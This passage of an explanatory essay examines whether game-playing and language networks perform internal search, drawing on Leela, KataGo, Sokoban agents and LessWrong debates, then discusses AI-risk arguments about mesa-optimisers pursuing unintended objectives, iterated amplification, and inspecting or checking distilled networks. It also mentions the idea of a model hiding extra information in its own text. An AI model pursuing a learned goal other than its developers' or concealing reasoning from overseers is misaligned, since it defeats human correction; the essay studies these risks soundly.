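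The evidence from games is better, since the search records led to more wins in three of the four models. However, the win rates of the models without written reasoning are all multiples of 5 per cent, so each model may have played as few as 20 games. If so, the lead of 45 per cent over 35 per cent is a difference of only two wins.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the search finds better moves and its records include alternative moves. Training on examples with the search's moves but no alternatives would separate these effects. Molfetta and colleagues found that their trained model tends to win when its moves agree with those of a fresh search, but the same would be expected of any player that makes good moves, however it chooses them.

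### Trees that decide where to sample

Other methods use a tree to collect better training data, without training the model to imitate the search's choices. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) starts from complete answers and looks for points where the model should have done better. If the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time from a certain point but this answer failed, the shortfall is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, whereas a failure from a point with a 10 per cent chance of success gives only 0.1. The search samples new continuations from the point with the largest shortfall.

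When three continuations share the same beginning, training would count the later part of the answer three times, so each continuation gets a weight of one-third. In a test with 15 extra continuations, the relative bias in the estimated direction of improvement stayed at about 0.13 with the weights but rose to 0.49 without them. Choosing where to branch after seeing the results still adds some bias, which the researchers accept because it helps them find more rare successes.

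With the same number of sampled answers, this method beat PPO on four Qwen3 models, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in average accuracy and by 0.4 to 2.3 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Lu and colleagues tested the models without search, so these gains are in the network itself. The gains are small, but they suggest that a tree can improve accuracy without making the model lose its rarer solutions.

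Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train models that take many turns with tools, and do so without a value model. If the program samples four complete attempts and branches twice from each at random turns, it gets 12 endings for roughly the cost of eight complete attempts. Each turn then receives a credit V, a weighted average of the results that followed it, measured relative to the other attempts. The credit sets a target

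q = 1/2 + V/τ

where 1/2 means leaving the turn as likely as before, and τ limits how far one round can change it. As in AlphaZero, the results of a tree become a fixed target for the network, but the target covers only turns that the model actually took. On research tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.97 points higher than with GRPO.

### Searching in writing

A language model also has a fixed number of layers, but it reads each token it has written before producing the next. On a set of competition problems from 2024, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, produced over thousands of forward passes that can build on earlier conclusions. The model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. As it reasons, it can propose an approach, follow it until it reaches a contradiction, and then try another.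 A network could search in this way even if each pass could only suggest a plausible next step or recognise a bad one.

The limits that researchers have found in single passes therefore don't directly apply to models that write out their steps. Leela's network has to find a mate in five within 15 layers, while a model that writes can work through the moves one at a time and correct a first choice that turns out badly. But the small transformers trained to search graphs still struggled with large graphs when they wrote out their steps.

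R1 also sometimes gets stuck on problems it can solve in another attempt. It solved 79.8 per cent of AIME problems in one attempt but 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts, and taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek's developers conclude that majority voting or MCTS can complement the model's own reasoning. In *Extracting search trees from LLM reasoning traces reveals myopic planning*, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed search trees from written reasoning and concluded that the planning was short-sighted.

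R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, learned to check its work and explore alternatives without first training on examples of such reasoning. Like the Sokoban agent that learned to plan from rewards, it had no search to imitate, though it had been trained on a large amount of human text. Its training data might also have included output from earlier reasoning models. To rule out that influence, the developers repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. It reached 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

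DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, many of them containing long written reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these solved 72.6 per cent of AIME problems in one attempt, while a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5 per cent, slightly more than the 53.3 per cent that rStar-Math reached at that size with 64 search trajectories. DeepSeek's small model had the advantage of a far larger teacher, but the comparison shows that a model can learn a great deal from the written record of another model's search in text.

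Researchers studying such a model have to look at its text as well as its activations, because a plan may exist only in what the model has written so far. They could test whether the written plan affects the answer by editing a written comparison between two approaches and checking whether the model's choice changes when it continues. Activation patching is a similar test that changes activations within a single forward pass.

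## Is such a network compiled search, a set of heuristics, or something else?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, we can see whether it compared two approaches before choosing one. Chess and Go networks produce no such record, and people looking at the same experiments describe the networks as compiled search, collections of heuristics, or a mixture of the two.

"Compiled search" combines two separate claims. On the stored-results reading, the weights hold conclusions that searches reached during training, such as that a knight sacrifice on g6 wins in a certain position, and the network retrieves them. On the internal-search reading, each time the network is given a position, its layers generate several continuations, evaluate them and choose a move based on the results.

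The stored-results reading can't be literally true of the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from 15.3 billion evaluations, about 57 per parameter. Each evaluation is one of 128 intervals and takes up to 7 bits, so a plain list would need nearly 400 bits per parameter, while a parameter usually has 32 or fewer. The network therefore has to use regularities, such as that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins material. A rule that evaluates a position from features of the present board, without working through consequences, is a heuristic. Apart from some memorised positions, then, stored results amount to heuristics fitted to a search.

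The heuristics reading holds that adding up many such rules is enough for the network to play well. Jenner and colleagues note some support for this in earlier work, which found that residual networks tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations.

On the mixed reading, the network looks ahead along some lines of play, while heuristics select those lines, judge the resulting positions and sometimes outweigh the look-ahead. Almost any result fits this reading unless it specifies where the look-ahead operates. Cruz begins to specify this, finding that different parts of Leela's network matter for different types of puzzle. For instance, two attention heads in layer 11 matter when all three moves land on the same square but play no significant role in other three-move puzzles.

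### What counts as search

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, defines search narrowly as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. In the comments, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that this describes only brute force. He defined general search as taking an objective from a broad class and returning a plan that scores well on it. He pointed out that people solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, and rarely go through possible solutions one by one.

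The essay's author replied that such thinking is not very search-like, and that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying any candidate solutions. Another commenter thought the definition would include even lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

Four simple cases show what depends on the definition:

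| | Compares candidates? | Accepts a new objective? | Looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete endgame table that lists the best move | No | No | No |
| Search of the whole game tree, with no heuristics | Yes | Yes, if the winning condition is an input | Yes |
| Recogniser of multi-move patterns | No | No | No, though it checks squares that later moves will use |
| Network that follows one line for three moves | No | Only if its judgement of the final position can change | Yes |

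The endgame table was produced by an exhaustive calculation, but looking up a position in it involves no search. Real tables usually list results instead of moves, so a program has to compare the results of all its legal moves. By the narrow definition, that comparison is a search one move deep.

At the other extreme, *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) points out that with unlimited computation the search tree covers the entire remaining game. A program that searches this way needs only the rules. To make it play noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses, a programmer would only need to change how it scores finished games.

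In the last row, the network looks ahead without searching. It bases the knight's move to g6 on the rook's mate on h4, without comparing this line to any other. Search can also happen without look-ahead, as when someone tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead. Cruz later found evidence of rival lines, but it does not establish that the network compares them.

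*searching for searching for search*, another LessWrong essay, tries to define search in a way that covers every kind, but concludes that the definition is too broad to be useful for examining a network. It suggests the more practical approach of looking for the parts of a search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options. There is fair evidence that Leela's network generates more than one line, but little evidence that it compares them. There is evidence of both generating and comparing in the Sokoban agent, which learned to push boxes from rewards alone, because competing routes suppress each other.

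### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, Beren Millidge explains his distinction by describing what each kind of optimiser would do with unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would find the best possible prediction of the solutions in its training data.

Suppose a type of position came up 100 times in training, and the searches chose move A 70 times and move B 30 times, although B always wins. A tree search with enough time would play B, but a network that perfectly learned the choices made in training would give A a probability of 70 per cent and B 30 per cent. A larger network would only get closer to those figures.

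Millidge's comparison assumes a fixed set of training data, whereas expert iteration keeps producing new data. If later searches find B more often, the training targets shift towards B, and so does the network's policy. With unlimited computation, what the network learns would depend on how good the searches become as well as on the initial data.

The distinction also doesn't settle which reading is right, because a network that learned to predict solutions, as Leela's did, might predict them by working them out. Millidge accepts this possibility, and mentions that language models can solve linear regression problems given in a prompt, perhaps by running an iterative procedure across their layers. But he doubts that a powerful search would fit into a single forward pass. He suggests that a language model might instead search across several passes, by hiding extra information in its text and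 reading it back later. He thinks this would probably be hard to learn in ordinary text generation, but notes that scratch-pads and external memory are meant to pass on information in this way.

### Does learning from a search produce a search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats AlphaZero's policy network as an uncertain case. It says the network probably does not search, but might fail in similar ways to a network that does, because "it is literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search".

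Training a network on a search's outputs determines what the network approximates, but not how it computes the approximation. The loss only compares the network's output with the search's target, so a lookup table and an internal search that gave the same probabilities in every training position would have the same loss.

Training on search results could still make an internal search more likely, since targets that depend on consequences favor any mechanism that tracks consequences. But the Sokoban agent learned to plan without such targets, and the graph transformers of Ye and colleagues learned either an algorithm or a heuristic from equally correct labels. Leela's network is also further removed from search than this argument suggests. According to Jenner and colleagues, it learned only from the results of searches that an earlier network had guided. Training on search results also doesn't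 guarantee that the network behaves like the search, which would find nearly all the solutions that Leela's network drops.

A network's architecture may be better evidence of how it works. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) compares a book of chess openings with a short program that could work out the same moves. The program takes less space but more time. A network has many parameters and a fixed number of steps, which favours storing moves over computing them. It adds that a transformer's layers do not share weights, so a network that evaluates positions at several stages has to learn the evaluation separately each time. The Sokoban agent runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can reuse what they have learned.

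The 2022 essay made a similar argument about computation, but allowed an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Randomly generated Sokoban levels nearly fit that exception, and researchers later found planning in networks that play them.

### Is behaviour enough?

Someone who only wants to predict a network's moves may not care how it computes them. The same essay argues that knowing a mechanism can be little help with prediction, and gives the 3n + 1 rule as an example. The rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. Someone can understand the rule completely and still have to run it to find out what happens. Similarly, Leela's network looks ahead in some puzzles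 and then plays the wrong move, so knowing that it looks ahead is not always enough to predict its move.

However, behavioural tests cover only the positions that people try. Several years of KataGo's results did not reveal that it would lose rings of stones. Knowing the mechanism did help with an untested case for the Sokoban agent. Taufeeque and colleagues knew which weights extend a route, and by strengthening them they got the agent to solve a level far larger than any in its training. An interpretation of the mechanism is useful in the same way if it helps us predict what the network will do in situations that nobody has tried.

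The readings differ in four such predictions:

| | Stored results | Heuristics | Internal search | Mixed reading | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | Fails without a close match in training | Does well where familiar features keep their meaning | Does well where its evaluations hold and the line fits into its layers | Does well on some kinds of line only | Yes, but the results fit several readings |
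| Changed goal | Has to learn again from the start | Keeps knowledge of how pieces move, loses many judgements | Needs only a new evaluation | Keeps its look-ahead, needs new judgements | Partly, with the variant Horde |
| More computation | No gain | Little gain | Steady gain | Gain where calculation matters | Yes in Sokoban, not in Leela's network |
| Use of parameters | Grows with the number of positions | Mostly features of the board | A compact procedure, used repeatedly | Both | Partly in Sokoban, hardly in Leela's network |

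### Fifteen knights and a missing king

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the widest test of unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, on data that excluded every position with a set of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. Then they tested it on such positions and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

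| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with sets of pieces absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

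A network that had only stored positions would do badly in the second row, but this network's performance hardly dropped. The low figures further down are harder to interpret, because many moves are equally good at the start of a game or with fifteen knights on the board, so a good move often differs from Stockfish's.

The network made illegal moves in only four puzzle positions, each time by moving a pinned piece (one that shields its own king). One of these moves would have been checkmate if it had been legal. Looking ahead to the opponent's reply would have exposed the errors, but the network handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly.

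Whole games give a clearer measure. Mészáros and colleagues played the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished about 105 Elo points above its opponents' average in standard chess and about 132 points below it in Chess960. Relative to Stockfish, which calculates afresh in both games, the network was therefore almost 240 points weaker in Chess960. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1,550 and 1,571, perhaps because human players also rely on familiar openings.

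The fall is smaller than pure memorization would produce, and it is consistent with a network that relies wholly or partly on heuristics. The network could still be searching internally, because a search that uses learned evaluations, such as KataGo's, also gets worse when those evaluations no longer apply. The network was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might have learned a different method.

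In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. Black has an ordinary army but a new goal, which is to capture every pawn. The network came last in this tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, according to the table of results (the paper's text gives 76 for Black, which is the total for both colours). Mészáros and colleagues say the network learned, as Black, that captures are good. But captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network may just be playing as it would there.

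Helpmates would separate the goal from the position more cleanly. In a helpmate, Black helps White checkmate Black's king, using an ordinary board and ordinary moves. Leela's network has no input for the goal, so researchers would have to train it further on helpmates. p.b. suggested this test on the reasoning that a general look-ahead procedure would carry over to helpmates, while most stored patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela's network to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition. Fast learning alone would therefore be consistent with several explanations. Nobody seems to have published a result.

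### Layers and parameters

Extra steps before the first move help the Sokoban agent, as the internal-search reading predicts. Leela's network cannot take extra steps, but researchers can look at how its preferences change from layer to layer. NicholasKees and janus expected transformers to find candidate answers in early layers and refine them later. In Leela's network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found almost no correlation between the middle layers' ranking of moves and the final ranking, which took shape only in the last few layers. This counts against a search that gradually improves a list of candidates the network's output step can read, but the network could still be searching over candidates stored in a form that step cannot read.

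There is less evidence about how the networks use their parameters. According to p.b., a network that moves from patterns towards a search algorithm should eventually discard much of its stored knowledge, because the algorithm makes that knowledge unnecessary. Jenner sees no such turning point. He imagines a scale from a lookup table to a tree search without heuristics, and places Leela's network far from both ends. Of its 360 attention heads, 78 follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, but Jenner and colleagues think these heads also do simpler work unrelated to look-ahead. In the Sokoban agent, 59 of 96 channels represent routes, so planning takes up much of what that network computes. Nobody has made a comparable count for Leela's network.

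## What does the answer change in arguments about AI risk?

A network that searches internally needs a standard for ranking the options it considers, and it may learn a different standard from the one its developers intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) based an argument about AI risk on this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimiser. Its mesa-objective is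 whatever its search uses to rank plans, which developers don't choose even though they choose the loss.

The argument has four steps:

1. Some tasks are so varied that ready-made responses cannot cover them well.
2. Training favours compact policies, and a search procedure is a compact way to produce good behaviour in many situations.
3. Training on such tasks may therefore produce a mesa-optimiser.
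4. Training selects networks by their outputs on the training data, so a mesa-objective can differ from the intended one and still pass.

As an example of the last step, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes would not reveal which. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. The researchers worry that the skill carries over to new situations without the intended goal.

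In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger et al. did not think that the systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimisers. They noted that noughts and crosses needs no mesa-optimiser, because simple rules suffice for perfect play. They gave chess and Go as examples of games where heuristics alone don't scale. They thought a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

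Hubinger later suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already does some search, and that it would have to search more to match the full program. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a larger network trained the same way might stop doing anything like a tree search. The experiments on Leela's network support a weaker version of Hubinger's suspicion, since they showed look-ahead in some positions but little sign that the network compares lines of play. To test Shah's prediction, researchers would have to repeat those experiments on networks of several sizes.

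### Why varied tasks might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues support the step from varied tasks to search with a simple model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so 5 bits pick one plan out of 32. Training has P bits to spend. Making a network that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Each situation then gets a total of

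(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x (both invented). The table gives the bits available per situation.

| Number of situations | No search | 5 bits of search | 50 bits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.9 | 50 |

When a network faces only ten situations, the best use of training is to prepare a response to each. Training can prepare hardly anything for a thousand situations, so a network that searches has the advantage there, because it can apply its whole search to the situation it is in.

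The column for 5 bits is probably the most relevant to a policy network. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's computing power limits x, and that limit may be low for a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. In that case, the best network adds a little search to its prepared responses. We also can't use the model to work out how far chess favours search, because N counts only situations that need completely different policies. A knight fork wins material in a vast number of positions, so N is much smaller than the number of positions.

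### Short programs and fast programs

The claim that search is compact rests on program length. In a long maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a program that can find a path through any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the search program.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov accepts that search programs are short but denies that training selects for short programs. Human programmers favor them because programmers' time is scarce and computer time is plentiful. In training, the amount of computation is fixed in advance, for example at 50 sequential steps with a certain amount of memory, and gradient descent selects for the best approximate solution within those limits. Every candidate that a search evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better policy.

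John Wentworth defends the compactness argument by counting weights. A procedure that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. This works only if search needs fewer parameters than heuristics do, which nobody has shown for the networks in use. In a transformer, whose layers don't share weights, search may well need more.

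Hubinger and colleagues anticipate part of Vendrov's objection. They expect a limit on running time to shift computation into training, and memory to favour search because it lets a network spread a calculation over several steps. The evidence of search is indeed stronger for the Sokoban agent, which has memory, than for Leela's network, which has none. Vendrov could have predicted this too, since he makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit. But the difference suggests that a network's architecture and task are a better guide to whether it searches than the general argument from compactness.

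Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building tree search into a system reduces the benefit of a mesa-optimiser, because the system then needs less further optimisation. This reasoning is incomplete for expert iteration, because the network's loss measures how well it predicts the result of MCTS. Although MCTS does much of the work of choosing moves, a network that could work out that result for itself would still have a lower loss.

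Even if Vendrov is right, a network could pursue a goal without searching. A thermostat compares the temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without considering alternatives. Vendrov restricts his argument to search and says training might well produce networks that control their surroundings this way.

### Search without a clean goal

In the discussion with Hubinger, Shah argued that heuristics are enough to reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another participant answered with an artificial ten-turn game. Each turn, a player adds an A or a B to a string of text, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the string with an unrecognisable one. The first player wins if the final string starts with a 1 in binary. Heuristics seem useless here because the scrambling removes any pattern, but a tree search only has to check 1,024 endings. Shah replied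 that he meant realistic tasks, though he could not yet define them.

Shah's other objection concerns the mesa-objective. He thinks training may well produce systems that can apply broad skills in unfamiliar areas but don't divide neatly into a goal and a set of skills for reaching it. He gives the example of a person who wants a family and later decides to devote their life to public service instead. We could not have predicted this by identifying a single goal in advance. If AI systems are like this, no single mesa-objective explains what they do outside their training. Shah doesn't find this reassuring, since a system whose goals change could be more dangerous than one with a fixed goal.

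Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The Sokoban agent is a small-scale example of how an objective can differ from the reward. Its training penalised every step, but the closest thing it has to an objective, the strength of a route's activation, doesn't reflect the route's length. The objective and the reward agreed well enough in training that the difference hardly mattered.

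Marius Hobbhahn, also an AI safety researcher, expects networks to search but doubts that anyone will find a separate part that does it. He thinks a feed-forward network has too few steps to repeat one simple procedure many times, so it will combine heuristics with fragments of search spread through all its layers. A grandmaster with one second to move similarly relies on habits formed by earlier calculation. If Hobbhahn is right, internal search would grow gradually as models improve, and there would be no clear moment when a network becomes a mesa-optimiser.

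One of Hobbhahn's testable predictions is that networks trained on mazes or chess will not repeat one procedure the way a human programmer would. Leela's network fits this prediction because different attention heads serve different kinds of tactic. So does the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied in 2026, whose candidate moves depend on largely separate sets of features. The graph transformers of 2025 are harder to reconcile with his general view because they learned an exact and regular algorithm. The Sokoban agent also repeats one procedure to extend its routes, but Hobbhahn allows that recurrent networks may behave differently. He also warns that results from toy models may not carry over to large ones, so the regular procedures found in small networks may be weak evidence about larger ones.

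### Does a copied planner keep its aims?

A network could serve a goal without searching for ways to reach it. AlphaZero's search favours moves that lead to wins, and training makes the network favour the same moves. A network that copied the search perfectly would sacrifice its queen exactly when the search would, even if nothing in the network represented winning. If imitation passes on the search's goal in this way, it matters less for safety whether the network itself searches.

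This argument assumes that the planner has a definite aim. Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen, two writers on AI safety, have disputed whether this is true of AlphaZero. Turner holds that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that seek reward. In a passage quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". On this view, AlphaZero's search follows the network's learned value estimates, so the program may aim at something that only correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would agree that a program optimises reward if most of its strength came from searching through to actual results.

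Gwern replied that a longer search reaches more finished games, whose true results gradually replace the network's estimates. With enough search, errors in the estimates no longer matter. He compared the network to a cache, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to recompute them, and said that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. He also pointed out that Go programs based on MCTS give up territory when they are ahead and take risks when they are behind, because their search counts wins and ignores the margin.

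Gwern is right about unlimited search, but no Go program comes close to it. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost most of its games against the ring attack, because its value network rated doomed stones as safe. In those positions it followed an estimate that no longer predicted winning, as Turner describes. Gwern's description fits better in ordinary positions, where the results of millions of games had corrected the estimate.

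The comparison with a cache also fits the whole program better than it fits the network alone, because the network produces outputs even for positions that no search has examined.

The network doesn't quite copy a preference for winning, either. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* describes AlphaGo's policy network as an "adaptation executor", which carries out learned responses without working out their consequences. A commenter added that the visit-count targets of later programs reflect which moves are worth exploring. A type of move that usually fails but is sometimes brilliant deserves some exploration, even if its average result is poor. A network that samples moves from its probabilities would therefore sometimes play a move that was only worth checking.

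To find out whether aims carry over, researchers could train two networks of the same design, one on a search that counts only wins and the other on a search that counts points. They could then test both in positions where one move always wins by 1 point, while another wins by 20 points four times out of five and otherwise loses by 5. The risky move averages 15 points but wins less often. If the networks inherited the searches' aims, the first should choose the safe move and the second the risky one, even in kinds of position that neither met in training. If they differ only in familiar kinds of position, they have learned only habits that serve those aims.

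Leela's network provides some evidence against the idea that a network completely inherits the aim of the search it was trained to imitate. In some puzzles, its last layers override a correct solution that the original search would find, so its move doesn't serve that aim.

### A tool that anyone can put inside a search

A network that does no search when it runs can still pursue a goal persistently if it recognizes the kind of situation it is in, so the lack of search doesn't show that it is a tool rather than an agent. When an opponent blocks a chess network's attack, the network gets the new position as input and may output a move that attacks in another way. It can do this without a plan, as long as it responds well to each position that arises.

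The conclusion also leaves out what people can do with the network afterwards. Adding search makes Leela's policy much stronger without changing its weights. A language model can do much of such a search itself by writing out its reasoning. Testing the network alone therefore can't show whether the whole system will search at run time.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out why people expect advanced AI systems to be goal-directed. One reason is that training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, and evidence that networks don't search internally would weaken it. Another is that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Evidence about a network's internals doesn't affect that reason, because developers add search deliberately when it improves results, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

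There is still a good case that a bounded policy is safer. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that learns to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. If the robot searches for ways to get more dust, it may discover that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A robot that had only learned to vacuum dusty floors would leave the plant alone. Vendrov's intuition is that search processes are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations than other, equally capable goal-directed processes.

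Evidence from chess gives this case some support. The transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained played much worse when they shuffled the starting position. A policy that gets weaker in unfamiliar situations is less likely to pursue a wrong goal there with full skill. Developers can also limit a policy easily, for example by not giving it memory or a search program. Hobbhahn considers long-term planning the part of mesa-optimisation that raises the risk most, and a long plan is hard to fit into one forward pass.

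These limits hold only as long as everyone who has the weights respects them. They also protect less as training covers more of the world, because fewer situations are unfamiliar. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's task narrow to make mesa-optimisers less likely. The case for a bounded policy is strongest for narrow systems, such as a network that only plays chess.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

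The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw expert iteration as a possible way to build safe systems. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures what people want. His proposal, iterated amplification, tries to do without one:

1. Start with a weak policy A that behaves as its developers intend.
2. Amplify it by calling A many times on parts of a problem and combining the answers.
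3. Distil the result by training A to give the combined answer directly.
4. Repeat with the improved A.

Suppose someone asks whether a new medicine is safe for a patient who takes four others. The amplified system might query A about each pair of medicines and then about the whole list. After distillation, A answers the original question directly, and the next round of amplification can use A for harder questions.

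In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network and the amplification is MCTS. In *fig's shortform*, fig points out that Christiano's summary gets some details wrong, though the comparison doesn't depend on them. For instance, the summary mentions rollouts (games played to the end within the search), which AlphaGo Zero doesn't use.

The hope for safety works like a proof by induction. If the first policy is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, and if amplification and distillation both preserve this, then every later policy is aligned too. Christiano says MCTS would not preserve alignment if it were used to pursue a simple goal in the real world. A commenter explains that this is because optimising an imperfect goal strongly enough leads away from what people want. Christiano hopes letting a policy "think longer" would make it more capable and perhaps better aligned.

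Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. He imagines people who each carry out small steps of an optimisation algorithm that they don't understand. They may all mean well, but none can tell whether the whole calculation serves a good purpose. He therefore asks for a narrower assumption about which combinations are safe.

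Distillation could produce an unsafe system even if amplification is safe. A commenter named Ofer called safe distillation the hardest part of the proposal, since ordinary supervised learning doesn't guarantee safety. The new policy may match the amplified system on the training questions but differ on others. What the network learns affects which failures to expect. If it has learned heuristics fitted to the amplified system's answers, it will probably go wrong where those heuristics stop working. If it has become a mesa-optimiser, it could answer unfamiliar questions competently while pursuing a different objective.

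Small errors could also add up. If each round preserved the intended behaviour on 99 per cent of the questions where it still held, and nothing repaired the damage, the behaviour would remain on about 61 per cent of questions after 50 rounds. AlphaGo Zero can repair errors because every game ends with a winner under the rules, however badly both sides play. A system that answers questions about medicines or policy generally has no such signal. Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable.

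Amplification can correct some of A's mistakes, because it calls A many times and can compare the answers. But it won't reliably correct a mistake that A makes every time. KataGo's search has the same weakness when its network misjudges a ring of stones.

One proposed safeguard for distillation is adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a policy fail and trains the policy on them. Its results in KataGo have been discouraging so far, as new versions of the ring attack kept beating the defended networks. In 2017, Christiano put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train safe state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". Ofer was more pessimistic about development time, giving only a 5% chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one.

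### Reading a tree and reading weights

Distillation also makes a decision harder to inspect. After a tree search, a developer can list every line of play the program examined, how often it visited each one, and what value it found. The developer can also give the program a new goal by changing how it scores finished games.

One participant in the debate about compactness found built-in search less worrying than learned search because people can see where the objective is. Wentworth agreed that this would almost eliminate the problem of mesa-objectives, if we could rule out subtler search in the rest of the network.

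However, the network supplies much of what matters in an AlphaZero-style search. KataGo's tree can show that the program gave a position a 99 per cent chance of winning, but not that it misjudged a ring of stones or why. MuZero's tree is even harder to read, because its positions are hidden states that need not resemble a board. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar problem for systems that combine a built-in search with a learned model of the objective. The training data doesn't determine what such a model will output in unfamiliar situations.

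Reading the weights has worked best with the Sokoban agent, where researchers found the plan, erased parts of it and predicted what would happen. Researchers still disagree about whether what they found in Leela's network is look-ahead, and even clear evidence of look-ahead would not be enough to predict the network's move.

Vendrov doubts that being able to read a system's mechanism helps much in predicting its behavior, and suggests that an agent trained end to end may be safer than a system that writes ordinary computer code, because such code is more likely to search explicitly for ways to satisfy a simple, brittle objective. This concern is fair when the objective is hard to write down, but it has less force in chess, where the rules define the objective exactly and the search usually corrects the network's mistakes.

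Developers who distil a search can also keep it as a check on the network. Sandmann and colleagues did something close to this when they ran Leela's original search on thousands of puzzles and compared its choices with the network's. A developer could do the same with a sample of a deployed network's decisions, without understanding the network's weights. But the check would miss any mistake that the search shares with the network, and it works only where a program can simulate the consequences of an action.
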